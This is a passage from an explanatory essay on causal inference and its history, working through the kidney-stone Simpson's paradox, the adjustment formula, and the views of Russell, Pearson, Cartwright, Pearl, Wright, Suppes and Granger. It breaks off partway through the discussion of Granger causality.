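# How causation was formalized: causal graphical models, what they capture and what they suggest for a theory of agency

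## What a causal model is and what it means to formalize a concept

A causal model is a mathematical description of what affects what in some part of the world. It has variables, such as a patient's treatment and recovery, and assumptions about which of them directly influence which others. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science now use such models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables, often from data gathered without changing anything. For most of the twentieth century, many scientists and philosophers thought "cause" was too vague or too metaphysical for mathematics. That changed in the last decades of the century with the development of new tools, many of them by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators. Philosophers still dispute whether these tools define causation or only help people reason about it. Some researchers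 would like to formalize agency in the same way.

All the basic notions fit on one small set of medical data.

### The kidney-stone data

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared several ways of removing kidney stones. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 273 of 350 patients, or 78%. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), which removes the stone through a small cut in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350, or 83%, and cost the British health service about half as much. Shock waves from outside the body did better than either, at 92%, but textbook versions of the case leave them out.

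So B looks like the better operation. The picture changes once the patients are split by the size of their stones, as in the table that Gutmann (2025), in *Actions and their Effects*, uses for teaching:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

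Treatment A does better than B on small stones and on large stones, but worse when the two groups are combined. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and the arithmetic is correct. Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors gave A to 263 of the 343 patients with large stones but only 87 of the 357 with small ones. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) explains that doctors tried to reserve open surgery, which carries a risk of complications, for patients with very large stones. A's overall rate is therefore mostly its rate on hard cases, while B's is mostly its rate on easy ones.

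Suppose a hospital has to choose one operation for patients whose stones nobody has measured. Should it base the choice on the last column or on the other two?

### The model

Three variables matter here. Let Z be the size of the stone (small or large), X the treatment (A or B) and Y the outcome (success or failure). A variable in this sense is anything that can take different values for different patients.

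A causal graph joins the variables with arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. The kidney-stone graph has three:

- Z → X, because the doctors took the size of the stone into account when they chose the operation;
- Z → Y, because large stones are harder to remove;
- X → Y, because the operation makes a difference to the outcome (how much is the thing to find out).

Stone size is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so it would make them correlated even if both operations were equally good.

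The graph shows only which variables depend directly on which. A structural causal model adds the manner of the dependence, with one equation for each variable:

Z = f(U₁)

X = g(Z, U₂)

Y = h(X, Z, U₃)

Each U is a background variable, standing for everything outside the model that affects the variable on the left, such as diet, a surgeon's habits or luck. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of background variables, a set of variables inside the model, a function for each variable inside, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The equals sign works in one direction only. The size of a stone can affect which operation is chosen, but the choice doesn't change how large the stone was beforehand.

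Nobody knows the true functions, but it is easy to write down a set that reproduces the table. Let each U be a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the other two. The stone is small if U₁ falls below 0.51 (357 patients of 700). The patient gets A if U₂ falls below 0.24 when the stone is small, or below 0.77 when it is large. The operation succeeds if U₃ falls below the success rate in the matching cell of the table, which is 0.93 for A on a small stone. Simulating a great many patients with these three rules would give the proportions in the table. Those proportions are the observational distribution, which is the probabilities of the variables when nobody interferes.

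Assuming that the three U's are independent amounts to claiming that stone size is the only common cause in the hospital.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. To represent the order "everyone gets A", written do(X = A), we replace the equation for X with X = A and leave the equations for Z and Y unchanged. In the graph, the arrow from Z to X disappears because the stone no longer affects the choice.

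This differs from selecting the patients who happened to get A. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain that intervening on a variable changes the system, while conditioning on it only narrows attention to some of the cases. P(Y | X = A) is the success rate among people who received open surgery, three quarters of whom had large stones. P(Y | do(X = A)) is what the success rate would have been if all 700 patients had received it. They also point out the tacit assumption that the intervention has no side effects of its own. For example, a patient forced to take a drug despite a religious objection may respond differently from one who chose it.

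Standard probability theory has no symbol for the second quantity. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) uses the example "mud does not cause rain." Standard probability notation can express only that mud and rain are correlated. In the new notation, the sentence becomes P(rain | do(mud)) = P(rain | do(no mud)). A causal effect is a distribution P(y | do(x)), or the difference between two such distributions.

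A counterfactual concerns a single case. Suppose a patient with a large stone had treatment B, which failed, and we want to know whether A would have worked for him. (Statisticians call his outcome under A, which nobody observed, a potential outcome.) The model lets us answer in three steps. First, we use the failure to infer his background factors. Since B failed on a large stone, his U₃ was above 0.6875. Second, we replace the equation for X with X = A. Third, we compute Y again with the same U₃. A succeeds on a large stone if U₃ is below 0.73, so he would have recovered only if his U₃ was between 0.6875 and 0.73. Given that it was above 0.6875, the chance of that is about 14%.

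That figure depends on equations made up to fit the table. Suppose each patient instead has two independent background numbers, one that determines his outcome under A and one that determines it under B. Then the failure of B is no evidence about A, and the answer is 73%. Both versions reproduce the table and give the same result for every intervention on the treatment. Other versions that fit the data equally well give answers anywhere from 14% to 100%. So the graph and the data can be enough to determine the effect of an intervention but not a counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into levels of seeing, doing and imagining, and they prove that in almost all models the answers at one level don't determine the answers at the next.

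### The adjustment formula

The hospital wants P(y | do(x)) but has only the table. P′ denotes probabilities in the altered model, where the equation for X has been removed. The derivation follows Pearl, Glymour and Jewell and takes a few lines.

By definition, P(y | do(x)) = P′(y | x). Splitting the patients by stone size and adding up gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P′(y | x, z) P′(z | x).

In the altered model stone size has no influence on treatment, and nothing else links the two, so P′(z | x) = P′(z). The intervention did not touch the equation for Z, so there are as many large stones as before and P′(z) = P(z). Nor did it touch the equation for Y, so P′(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z): a given operation on a given size of stone succeeds as often as it did before, whoever chose it and why. Substituting these gives the adjustment formula,

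P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The do( ) has disappeared from the right-hand side, and everything left can be read off the table. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Gutmann works it through:

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

If everyone got A, about 83% of operations would succeed, and if everyone got B, about 78%. (By coincidence, these are nearly the raw percentages with the treatments swapped.) The raw comparison was misleading because it averaged A's two success rates using a mix of 25% small stones and 75% large, but B's using 77% small and 23% large. The formula uses the same mix for both treatments.

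If the doctors had chosen each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, there would have been no arrow from Z to X. The altered model would have had the same structure as the original, and comparing the two success rates would have been enough. This is why a randomized trial doesn't need the adjustment. More general rules, including the do-calculus, apply to larger graphs and unmeasured confounders.

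The answer for the kidney stones depends on the graph being correct. Bottou suggests that the graph may leave out whether an experienced surgeon was available, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its result. Nobody recorded this, and accounting for it might reverse the conclusion a second time.

In the original figures, "open surgery" covers several different operations, which the textbook table combines. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) lists the counts for each except ureterolithotomy, the removal of a stone from the tube between kidney and bladder. Subtracting those counts from the totals leaves 43 ureterolithotomies, all on small stones and all successful. Without them, A's record on small stones falls from 81 of 87 to 38 of 44, or 86%, and it no longer leads B on those stones. The adjustment formula,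 applied to the remaining 657 patients, still favours A, but only by 79% to 77%. Neither this lead nor the original five-point lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. The example still illustrates the method just as well, but it is a weaker guide to treating kidney stones than its fame suggests. The position of the stone looks like a reasonable candidate for a fourth variable.

### If the third variable were an effect of the treatment

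The finer table is not always the right one to trust, as the same numbers can show. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) considers a case where the two groups of patients differ in whether they caught an infection after the operation, and the operation affects the risk of infection. The table can represent this case if "small stones" is relabeled "no infection" and "large stones" is relabeled "infection", with every count unchanged.

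The arrow between X and Z now runs the other way, from treatment to infection. No arrow enters X, so intervening on X removes no arrows, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The raw figures of 78% for A and 83% for B are therefore correct, and the hospital should choose B.

In this version of the story, A gives an infection to 263 of its 350 patients, and B to only 80 of 350. A's patients do better than B's among both the infected and the uninfected, but A puts far more people into the infected group, which does worse. Those extra infections are part of A's effect. Averaging over the two groups with the same weights for both operations would treat A and B as if they caused infections equally often, which would leave out A's main drawback. The derivation fails at the step that replaces P′(z | x) with P(z), because the number of infections depends on which operation people get.

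Both graphs can produce this table exactly, so no statistical test on these three variables could show which one is right, however many patients there were. To choose between them, one needs to know that surgeons see a stone before they operate and an infection afterwards.

Definitions of confounding that mention only association are therefore too broad. Julious and Mullee (1994) discussed the 1986 data in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, and Charig (1995), replying in a letter under the same heading, quotes their definition that confounding occurs when the exposure and the outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. Stone size and the infection both fit this definition, yet one should adjust for stone size but not for the infection if the aim is to estimate the whole effect of the operation. To distinguish the two, the definition has to refer to causes, as "common cause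 of the treatment and the outcome" does.

### Carnap's requirements for an explication

The example replaced everyday expressions ("affects", "works better", "would have recovered") with exact ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he set out requirements for it. In one of his examples, the word "fish" once included whales because they live in water, but zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one because they could state many more general truths about it. Bareinboim and colleagues give computation as another precedent. People understood it only semi-formally until Alan Turing and others defined it mathematically.

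Carnap thought an explication should be judged by whether the new concept is satisfactory. He thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is correct, because the old concept is vague and there is nothing exact for the new one to match. He named four requirements for a satisfactory concept.

The first is similarity to the old concept. The definition has to apply in most cases where people already speak of causes, so that rain counts as a cause of mud and mud does not count as a cause of rain, but it may depart considerably from ordinary use. The second is exactness. The rules for using "cause" must be definite enough that two people who accept the same model of the kidney-stone patients arrive at the same effect for open surgery, and they must connect "cause" with concepts that are already exact, such as probability. The third is fruitfulness. A fruitful concept figures in many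 general statements, whether empirical laws or theorems, so a definition of cause would have to yield results that hold for any treatment and any disease, not just the case that prompted it. The last is simplicity, which Carnap wanted only as far as the other three permit. If two definitions of cause did equally well on those, he would have chosen the one with the shorter statement and the simpler laws.

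## The view that science has no place for causes

Carnap's requirements are for replacing a concept that people want to keep, but Bertrand Russell, in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), proposed to get rid of "cause" altogether. He said that philosophers of every school believed science rests on a law of causality, which holds that every event has a cause and that the same cause always has the same effect. He called this law "a relic of a bygone age, surviving, like the monarchy", only because people wrongly thought it harmless.

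### The arguments of 1912

Russell began with Baldwin's Dictionary, a reference work for philosophers, which gave three mutually contradictory definitions. The first made causality the necessary connection of events in time, and defined "necessary" as what is true and would be true under all circumstances. Russell objected that a complete statement such as "Charles I's head was cut off" is true or false whatever the circumstances. Only a statement with a variable, like "if x is a man, x is mortal", can hold under all circumstances or fail under some. In a causal law the variable must be the time, so the best reading he could give the definition was that for every event e₁ there is an event e₂ and an interval τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ.

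The second definition described the thought of one process happening "in consequence of" another, rather than the process itself, and "in consequence of" already means "caused by". In the third, the cause stops at the moment the effect begins. Between any two instants there are others, so a cause with no gap before its effect has to last for some time. If it changes during that time, only its final part can matter, then only the final part of that part, and so on without end. If it doesn't change, nothing explains why the effect began then and not earlier. He concluded that some interval must separate cause and effect.

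That interval leads to Russell's strongest argument, according to *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack* (Jovanović and Lazarević, 2025). Suppose that putting a penny in a machine's slot makes a ticket come out. This can happen many times, but the penny alone doesn't guarantee the ticket, because an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket appears. We can add to the cause that there was no earthquake, that the machine was working, and so on until the ticket is guaranteed. But the cause then includes the machine's whole surroundings, in a state that will almost certainly never occur again.

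According to Russell, physicists use equations instead. For bodies that attract one another by gravity, the positions and velocities at one instant determine the positions at every other instant. Nothing in the calculation counts as a cause or an effect; "there is merely a formula". The present state of the solar system determines where the planets were last year as strictly as where they will be next year, so nothing in the law matches the idea that causes bring about their effects and not the reverse. He thought people got that idea from their own experience of willing things.

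Russell considered the objection that our wishes can change the future but not the past. He answered that "effect" just means something later than its cause, so it is true by definition that we have no effects on the past. Huw Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's, thinks this answer fails to address the objection. If someone holds a ticket for a lottery drawn yesterday and doesn't know the result, it is still pointless to do anything now to make it the winning ticket, and Russell's definition of "effect" doesn't explain why.

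Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Conflicting dictionary entries show that a word is vague, and Carnap saw vagueness as a reason to define a word better. Russell's remark that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences is also weak. In a passage that Price quotes, the philosopher Patrick Suppes replied that nearly every issue of *Physical Review* had an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title.

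The penny argument does defeat the law of causality, but a definition of cause need not include that law. Jovanović and Lazarević use the philosopher David Lewis's account, on which, roughly, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. A person presses the button on a coffee machine and gets coffee. Pressing such a button doesn't always produce coffee, since some machines are unplugged. But this machine was plugged in and would not have made coffee if nobody had pressed the button, so the press caused the coffee. That claim is about one event in its actual surroundings, so nobody has to list those surroundings or wait for them to recur. The background variables of a structural causal model similarly represent the surroundings without listing them.

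### Pearson's replacement for causes

The statistician Karl Pearson also thought science no longer needed causes, and he proposed correlation as a substitute. In 1888 Francis Galton had compared people's forearm lengths with their head sizes and found a number for how well one predicts the other, the same in both directions. In a passage that Pearl quotes, Pearson later recalled that he saw correlation as a broader category than causation, with causation as its limit. Correlation was appealing because in medicine or psychology hardly anything is always followed by the same thing, but a degree of association can be measured for almost anything.

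In the third edition of *The Grammar of Science* (1911), Pearson called cause and effect a "fetish" and offered in its place the contingency table, a table of how often each value of one variable occurs with each value of another. He thought scientists could always reduce the relation between two things to such a table.

The kidney-stone counts form a table of this kind, and the hospital could not work out from them alone which operation to choose. Galton himself had attributed the correlation between two organs partly to common causes.

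Pearl holds Pearson largely responsible for how statisticians went on to treat causation. Pearson kept it out of his technical papers, and some 25 years passed before Ronald Fisher formulated the randomized experiment. According to Pearl, this was still the only causal concept that mainstream statisticians accepted in 1996. An encyclopedia of statistics had twelve pages on correlation and only two on causation, one of them spent on showing that correlation doesn't imply causation. Terry Speed, a former president of the Biometric Society, advised statisticians to consider causality "preferably not at all". Economists and social scientists, who looked to statisticians for guidance, became just as cautious.

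This is an advocate's history, supported by quotations and page counts rather than a survey of what students learned. Pearl doubts that one man was solely responsible. He thinks the deeper reason was that statisticians had no notation for causal claims and so could not develop a science of them.

### Newton's laws and a mass on a dome

John D. Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, is also sceptical, but he argues from the history of physics. If the principle that cause and effect govern nature rules nothing out, he says, then calling a theory "causal" adds nothing to it. If the principle does rule something out, physicists may later discover that very thing. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, yet by the nineteenth century physicists had grudgingly accepted that gravity works that way. Later thinkers equated causation with determinism,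 until quantum theory gave only a probability of one half that a radium-221 atom will decay in the next 30 seconds.

One of his examples needs only Newton's laws. A point of unit mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome, and r is its distance from the top, measured along the surface. The surface at r lies (2/3g)r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For this shape the outward force on the mass is √r, so Newton's second law becomes

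d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is r = 0 at all times, so that the mass never moves. In another, r = 0 until some time T, and from then on

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the equation holds. In this solution the mass rests at the top until time T and then slides off, although nothing has pushed it. T can be any time, and Newton's theory contains no probabilities for its possible values.

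No real dome has this shape, because the shape's curvature becomes infinite at the top and real surfaces are made of atoms. The example still shows that "every event has a cause" doesn't follow from Newton's laws. But Norton accepts that a push makes a real ball roll off a real dome, and the example gives no reason to doubt it.

### Effective and ineffective strategies

The best-known reply to the sceptics concerns action. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), Nancy Cartwright distinguished causal laws from laws of association, which state only how often one thing goes with another. She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal laws from laws of association, but she thought we can't do without causal laws.

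She had received a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. The company wrote that she would not live longer if she owned one of its policies, although the people it insured did live longer on average than customers of ordinary insurers. She added that spraying oil on swamps is a good way to stop malaria from spreading, whereas burying contaminated blankets is useless. Such claims are true or false whatever anyone wants or believes. She concluded that the difference between an effective strategy and an ineffective one depends on causal laws "and on nothing weaker".

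A follower of Russell might look for a finer association, for instance by comparing teachers who bought a policy with teachers who didn't. Somebody then has to decide that occupation is the right thing to hold fixed. The infection version of the kidney-stone table shows that holding the wrong thing fixed leads to the wrong operation. (Cartwright's own rule was to hold fixed the other causes of the effect, which uses the notion of cause again.)

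Exact physical laws don't settle the matter either. From a complete description of a world in which the teacher signs the form, a physicist could in principle calculate what follows. But the laws work in both directions in time, so a different present requires a different past. Russell accepted this, writing that if our present wishes were different, the past would be different. In a world where the teacher signs, her earlier life must have differed somehow, and perhaps her health did too. To find out what signing would do for her, we have to change whether she signs while keeping her earlier health the same, and the equations of motion don't include that operation.

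The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Price quotes, found this a compelling case for keeping causal notions. But he rejected Cartwright's further view that causal laws are extra truths which physics leaves out, and compared it to believing in a causal fluid that is missing from the equations. He seems right to reject it, because her examples show that the distinction between strategies is objective and that agents need it, but not that it is a fundamental feature of the world. Field thought reconciling her point about strategies with Russell's about physics was probably the central problem in the metaphysics of causation.

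### Models of part of the world

Pearl's answer to that problem starts from Newton's law f = ma. Algebra lets us rearrange the equation, yet people say that force causes acceleration and never that acceleration causes force. For Pearl, "A causes B" refers to a model with the equation for A removed, and "B causes A" refers to a model with the equation for B removed. He then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world, which all the equations of physics describe together.

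Pearl concedes that causation disappears in a model of the entire universe, because nothing remains outside the model to intervene. But scientists usually model only part of the world and treat the rest as background. It then makes sense to ask what would happen if someone set one of the variables from outside.

Russell came close to saying this himself. He described "A causes B" as the simplest case of a practically isolated system, one that the rest of the universe does not in fact disturb beyond some margin of error. But he held that isolated systems matter only for discovering laws and have no importance in the finished structure of a science. Much of his disagreement with Pearl is therefore about whether to judge causal claims by the needs of a finished science or by those of, say, a hospital that has to choose between two operations and has no use for a model of the universe.

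Pearl also makes the bolder claim that the way we divide up the universe determines the direction of causation. His example is a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. If we model the part around the object, the motion of the hand changes the angle of a ray of light, and if we model the brain, the light makes the hand move. But both can be true of the same person, one after the other, so the two models may cover different parts of a loop. And mud doesn't cause rain, however we divide up the world. Drawing a boundary allows for an intervention, but what the intervention changes depends on the mechanisms inside the boundary. Pearl's own list of what a causal model adds to ordinary equations includes independent mechanisms as a separate item.

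### Causes outside fundamental physics

Russell was right about the law of causality, but his view that sciences look for causes only in their infancy is hard to defend now. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, accept something close to his conclusion about fundamental physics but reject his assumption that the other sciences reduce to it. That assumption was plausible in 1913 but, in their view, no longer is. Without it, there is little reason to expect medicine to stop looking for causes as it matures.

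His point about direction also largely holds. Jovanović and Lazarević note that physicists have since found that some processes in the weak interactions of subatomic particles are not symmetric in time. It is hard to see how these could explain why nobody can influence yesterday's lottery. The second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase, is a more promising source of direction. Combining it with the symmetric laws can give a relation that runs one way. The direction then comes from physics, though not from the equations of motion that Russell had in mind.

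Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes causes real. Norton compares causes to caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but heat flowing along a metal bar behaves just as if it did, because none of the heat is turning into work. He thinks causes are useful in the same way and are as real as caloric.

Price argues that causation may be indispensable and still come from us, particularly from our standpoint as agents, rather than from physics. He prefers to compare it to political authority. Someone who denies that kings rule by divine right need not become an anarchist, because people can confer authority themselves. Antony Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, likewise considers causation indispensable in practice though absent from fundamental physics.

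Jovanović and Lazarević draw the opposite lesson from the history of heat. Physicists gave up the idea that heat was a fluid but still took heat to be real, having found that it was the motion of particles. Causes could likewise be objective without being fundamental, if causal facts depend entirely on physical ones. They report that realism of some kind is still the dominant view among philosophers of causation. The comparison supports their view only if somebody can say what causes consist of, as physicists did for heat. The theories they list give rival answers, which appeal to physical processes, to probabilities or to what would otherwise have happened.

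## Earlier mathematical definitions of cause

Philosophers had not settled what causes consist of, but between 1920 and 1970 a geneticist, two philosophers and an economist described causes mathematically, using the correlations and probabilities that statisticians already worked with. All of them got further than Pearson, but each of their methods gives a wrong answer in some case simple enough to work out by hand.

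### Path analysis

Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to know why some guinea pigs have more white in their coats than others. In *The Relative Importance of Heredity and Environment in Determining the Piebald Pattern* (1920), he drew a diagram with arrows to each animal's coat from its heredity, environment before birth and irregularities in its development. Pearl credits him as the first to write down mathematically the assumption that X causes Y and not the other way round.

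Each arrow has a path coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the effect's other direct causes stay the same. To find the correlation between two variables, Wright multiplied the coefficients along each path that connects them and added up the products. A path may go backwards along arrows before it goes forwards, but not after.

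Take the arrows of the kidney-stone graph, with coefficients of 0.5 for Z → X, 0.4 for Z → Y and 0.3 for X → Y. The rule gives

correlation of Z and X = 0.5

correlation of X and Y = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

correlation of Z and Y = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

A scientist usually has the correlations and wants the coefficients. Write b for the coefficient of Z → Y and c for that of X → Y. Then

c + 0.5b = 0.5

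b + 0.5c = 0.55

The second equation gives b = 0.55 − 0.5c. Substituting this into the first gives 0.75c = 0.225, so c = 0.3. The effect of X on Y accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 correlation between them, and their common cause accounts for the other 0.2.

Dong (2024) works through the same calculation for the guinea pigs in *Wright's path analysis*. Let h, e and d be the coefficients for heredity, shared environment and irregular development. If the three causes are independent, h² + e² + d² = 1. Paths connect two littermates through their father's heredity, their mother's heredity and the environment they shared before birth. The coefficients between generations follow from Mendel's laws, and with random mating the correlation between littermates is h²/2 + e². A parent and its offspring are connected only through heredity, so their correlation is h²/2, and subtracting it from the correlation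 between littermates gives e². Wright found that in a randomly mated stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern, irregular development for 57.5%, and the shared environment for almost none.

These results depend on the arrows, which the correlations can't determine, just as the kidney-stone table couldn't. In the small example, suppose the arrow between Z and X ran from X to Z. Coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would still reproduce all three correlations, but raising X by one standard deviation would now raise Y by 0.5 standard deviations, because part of the effect would pass through Z. Or suppose we kept Z → X but reversed the arrow between X and Y, so that it ran from Y to X. Coefficients of 0.55 for Z → Y and about 0.32 for both Z → X and Y → X would fit just as well, and X would have no effect on Y.

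### Niles's attack

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University, a follower of Pearson, attacked the method in 1922. He denied that causation differed from correlation, because nobody had proved that the laws of nature hold by necessity. He also thought it a fallacy to assume that anyone could draw in advance a fairly simple diagram that truly represents how several variables act on one another. He argued that anyone who included the important causes, and then the causes of those causes, would "cover the whole universe" without finding a place to stop. Russell had raised much the same difficulty with his argument about the penny and the earthquake.

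Niles gave examples in which path coefficients had impossible values. Dong traces the mistake to Niles's diagrams, which had no arrowheads. In X ← Z → Y, Z makes X and Y correlated, while in X → Z ← Y it doesn't. The two look identical without arrowheads, so Niles wrote the wrong equations. He later blamed the draughtsman, but Dong finds this excuse unconvincing.

In *The Theory of Path Coefficients* (1923), Wright denied ever making "the preposterous claim" that his method deduces causal relations (quoted in Denis and Legerski, *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, 2006). The method assumes prior knowledge of those relations and combines it with correlations. He answered the worry about the whole universe only by saying that, in practice, one can isolate part of it satisfactorily.

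Dong thinks Niles's objection had merit, because Wright could not say what justifies the isolation. In the modern account, it is justified if the causes left out of a diagram are independent of one another, like the three U's in the kidney-stone model. A diagram may therefore omit a cause that affects only one of its variables, but not a cause that affects more than one.

Denis and Legerski conclude that researchers should stop associating path analysis with causation, since it is no more causal than ordinary regression. They are right that the arithmetic contains no causal knowledge, but Wright gave an example in which ignoring that knowledge leads to an absurd conclusion. In *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), he discussed data from the psychologist Barbara Burks on the intelligence-test scores of about 100 children living with their own parents and about 200 adopted in infancy. A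 regression predicted each child's score from the parents' scores and a grade for the home. The coefficient for the home was +0.35 among the adopted children and −0.13 among the others. If these coefficients were effects, a better home would raise the scores of adopted children and slightly lower those of children living with their own parents.

Wright said that the equations were good for prediction but that nobody had a right to give them a biological meaning. For a causal interpretation, he added the child's heredity as a separate variable. He assumed that it was correlated with the parents' scores and the home in ordinary families but not in adoptive ones. This left five unknown coefficients and only four equations for the ordinary families, so there was no unique solution. He considered it a merit of the method that it made this plain. He got a fifth equation by assuming that the home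 had similar effects in both groups, and could then reproduce the observed correlations in both with a positive effect of the home. He also made the strong assumption that only heredity and the home, as Burks had graded it, affected the scores of children in ordinary families. The regression had not shown that a causal interpretation needed any assumptions.

Even with the right arrows, Wright's method fails when the effects of the causes aren't additive. Let X and Z be independent coin tosses, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let Y be their product. Turning over either coin changes Y, but neither coin is correlated with Y, so Wright's rule gives both arrows a coefficient of zero. Dong notes that the effect of a gene can depend on the environment, which Wright's guinea-pig diagram doesn't allow for.

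The method had little influence until sociologists took it up in the 1960s. Dong doubts that Pearson's hostility to causes is the main explanation, because Wright needed correlation coefficients and statisticians were not used to assuming that an unobserved process produced their data until Fisher's work of the 1920s. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022) reports that the method is now widely used in systems biology and genomics.

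### Raising the probability of an effect

Wright took causal knowledge for granted and never tried to define "cause". The philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for causes in the pattern of probabilities itself. According to his common-cause principle, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. Once we know whether the common cause W occurred, learning about X tells us nothing more about Y:

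P(X and Y | W) = P(X | W) × P(Y | W).

Philosophers such as David Papineau then say that W "screens off" the correlation.

Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days. On those days, a barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.8. On other days, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. When the barometer falls, the probability of a storm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 overall. But on low-pressure days, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether or not the barometer falls.

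Patrick Suppes turned this into a definition in *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). An event C is a prima facie cause of a later event E if P(E | C) > P(E). Roughly, a prima facie cause is spurious if some still earlier event screens it off from E, and genuine otherwise. The falling barometer is a spurious cause of the storm. The definition uses only probabilities and the time order of events, so it would have reduced causation to things that Pearson accepted. It also allows causes that don't always produce their effects, which the law of causality that Russell attacked had ruled out.

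The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that Suppes's theory relies on a common cause always screening off its effects from each other, and that without this assumption it can classify a mere correlate as a cause. Suppose pressing a button either lights two lamps or does nothing, purely by chance. When the button is pressed, each lamp lights with probability 0.5, and so do both together, but screening off would require the probability of both to be 0.25. If one lamp lights a moment before the other, and nothing earlier determines the outcome, Suppes's definition counts the first lamp's lighting as a genuine cause of the second's.

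A reversal like that in the kidney-stone data does more damage. Cartwright used the example of a population in which smokers tend to exercise. With invented figures, let 80% of smokers have taken up exercise when young but only 20% of non-smokers, and let the rates of heart disease be as follows:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't | 40% | 30% |
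| Everyone | 16% | 25% |

Smoking raises the risk of heart disease in both groups but lowers it overall, so by Suppes's definition not smoking is a prima facie cause of heart disease and smoking is not. Exercise doesn't screen off not smoking from heart disease, because smokers and non-smokers still have different risks within each group, though the difference is in the opposite direction. If these are all the relevant facts, the definition counts not smoking as a genuine cause of heart disease.

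Cartwright's repair was to compare people who are alike in every other respect that matters to the effect. On her definition, C causes E if and only if

P(E | C, K) > P(E | K)

for every K, where K specifies which of the other causes of E are present. K leaves out anything that C itself brings about, for the reason that one should not hold an infection fixed when measuring the effect of the operation that led to it. Smoking now comes out as a cause of heart disease. But to write down K we have to know the other causes of E and the effects of C, so the definition contains the word it was meant to define.

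Holding every earlier fact fixed, whether or not it is a cause, doesn't avoid this problem. Sober notes that the theory needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If K includes enough to determine whether a person smokes, nobody with the same background made the other choice.

If the list is shorter, somebody has to choose what goes on it. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao) recounts that in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women, yet most departments showed no significant bias against women. Cartwright observed that people accept the departmental figures as a defence because applying to a crowded department is the kind of thing that causes rejection. They would not have accepted the defence if the gap had vanished when applicants were sorted by roller-skating skill.

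According to Hitchcock (1993), Ellery Eells, who developed his own probabilistic theory, agreed with Cartwright that causal laws don't reduce to probabilities. Cartwright's condition can still help a scientist who knows some causes to find others. Dong and colleagues object that it doesn't explicitly show how the causes are connected, and they credit Irzik and Meyer with proposing in 1987 that such reversals be analysed using Wright's diagrams instead. Reichenbach's idea remains in these diagrams as the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of every other variable except its own effects once we know its direct causes.

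### Granger causality

In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), the economist Clive Granger defined causation for quantities that change over time, such as prices and interest rates. X causes Y if we can predict the next value of Y better from all past information than from the same information without the history of X. "Better" means that the errors of the best prediction have a smaller variance.

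Nobody has all past information, so in practice economists fit two equations. One predicts Y from its own past values, and the other adds past values of X. If adding X reduces the prediction errors by more than chance would explain, X "Granger-causes" Y. Unlike correlation, this relation has a direction, and anyone with long enough time series for both variables can test for it.

Suppose the head office of a company picks a random price change Z each day. One shop applies it after one day and another after two, and each adds a random adjustment of its own:

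Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + noise

Let Z and both kinds of noise be independent from day to day, with variance 1. The second shop's past price changes don't help predict its next one, so the prediction error has variance 2. But yesterday's change at the first shop contains the same Zₜ₋₂, and using it reduces the variance to 1.5. A researcher who sees only the two shops' prices will find that X Granger-causes Y. Yet if the first shop's manager ignored head office and set the price by hand, the second shop's prices would not be affected. Adding Z to the data removes the mistake, because X then no longer improves the prediction, but the researcher has to know that Z exists.

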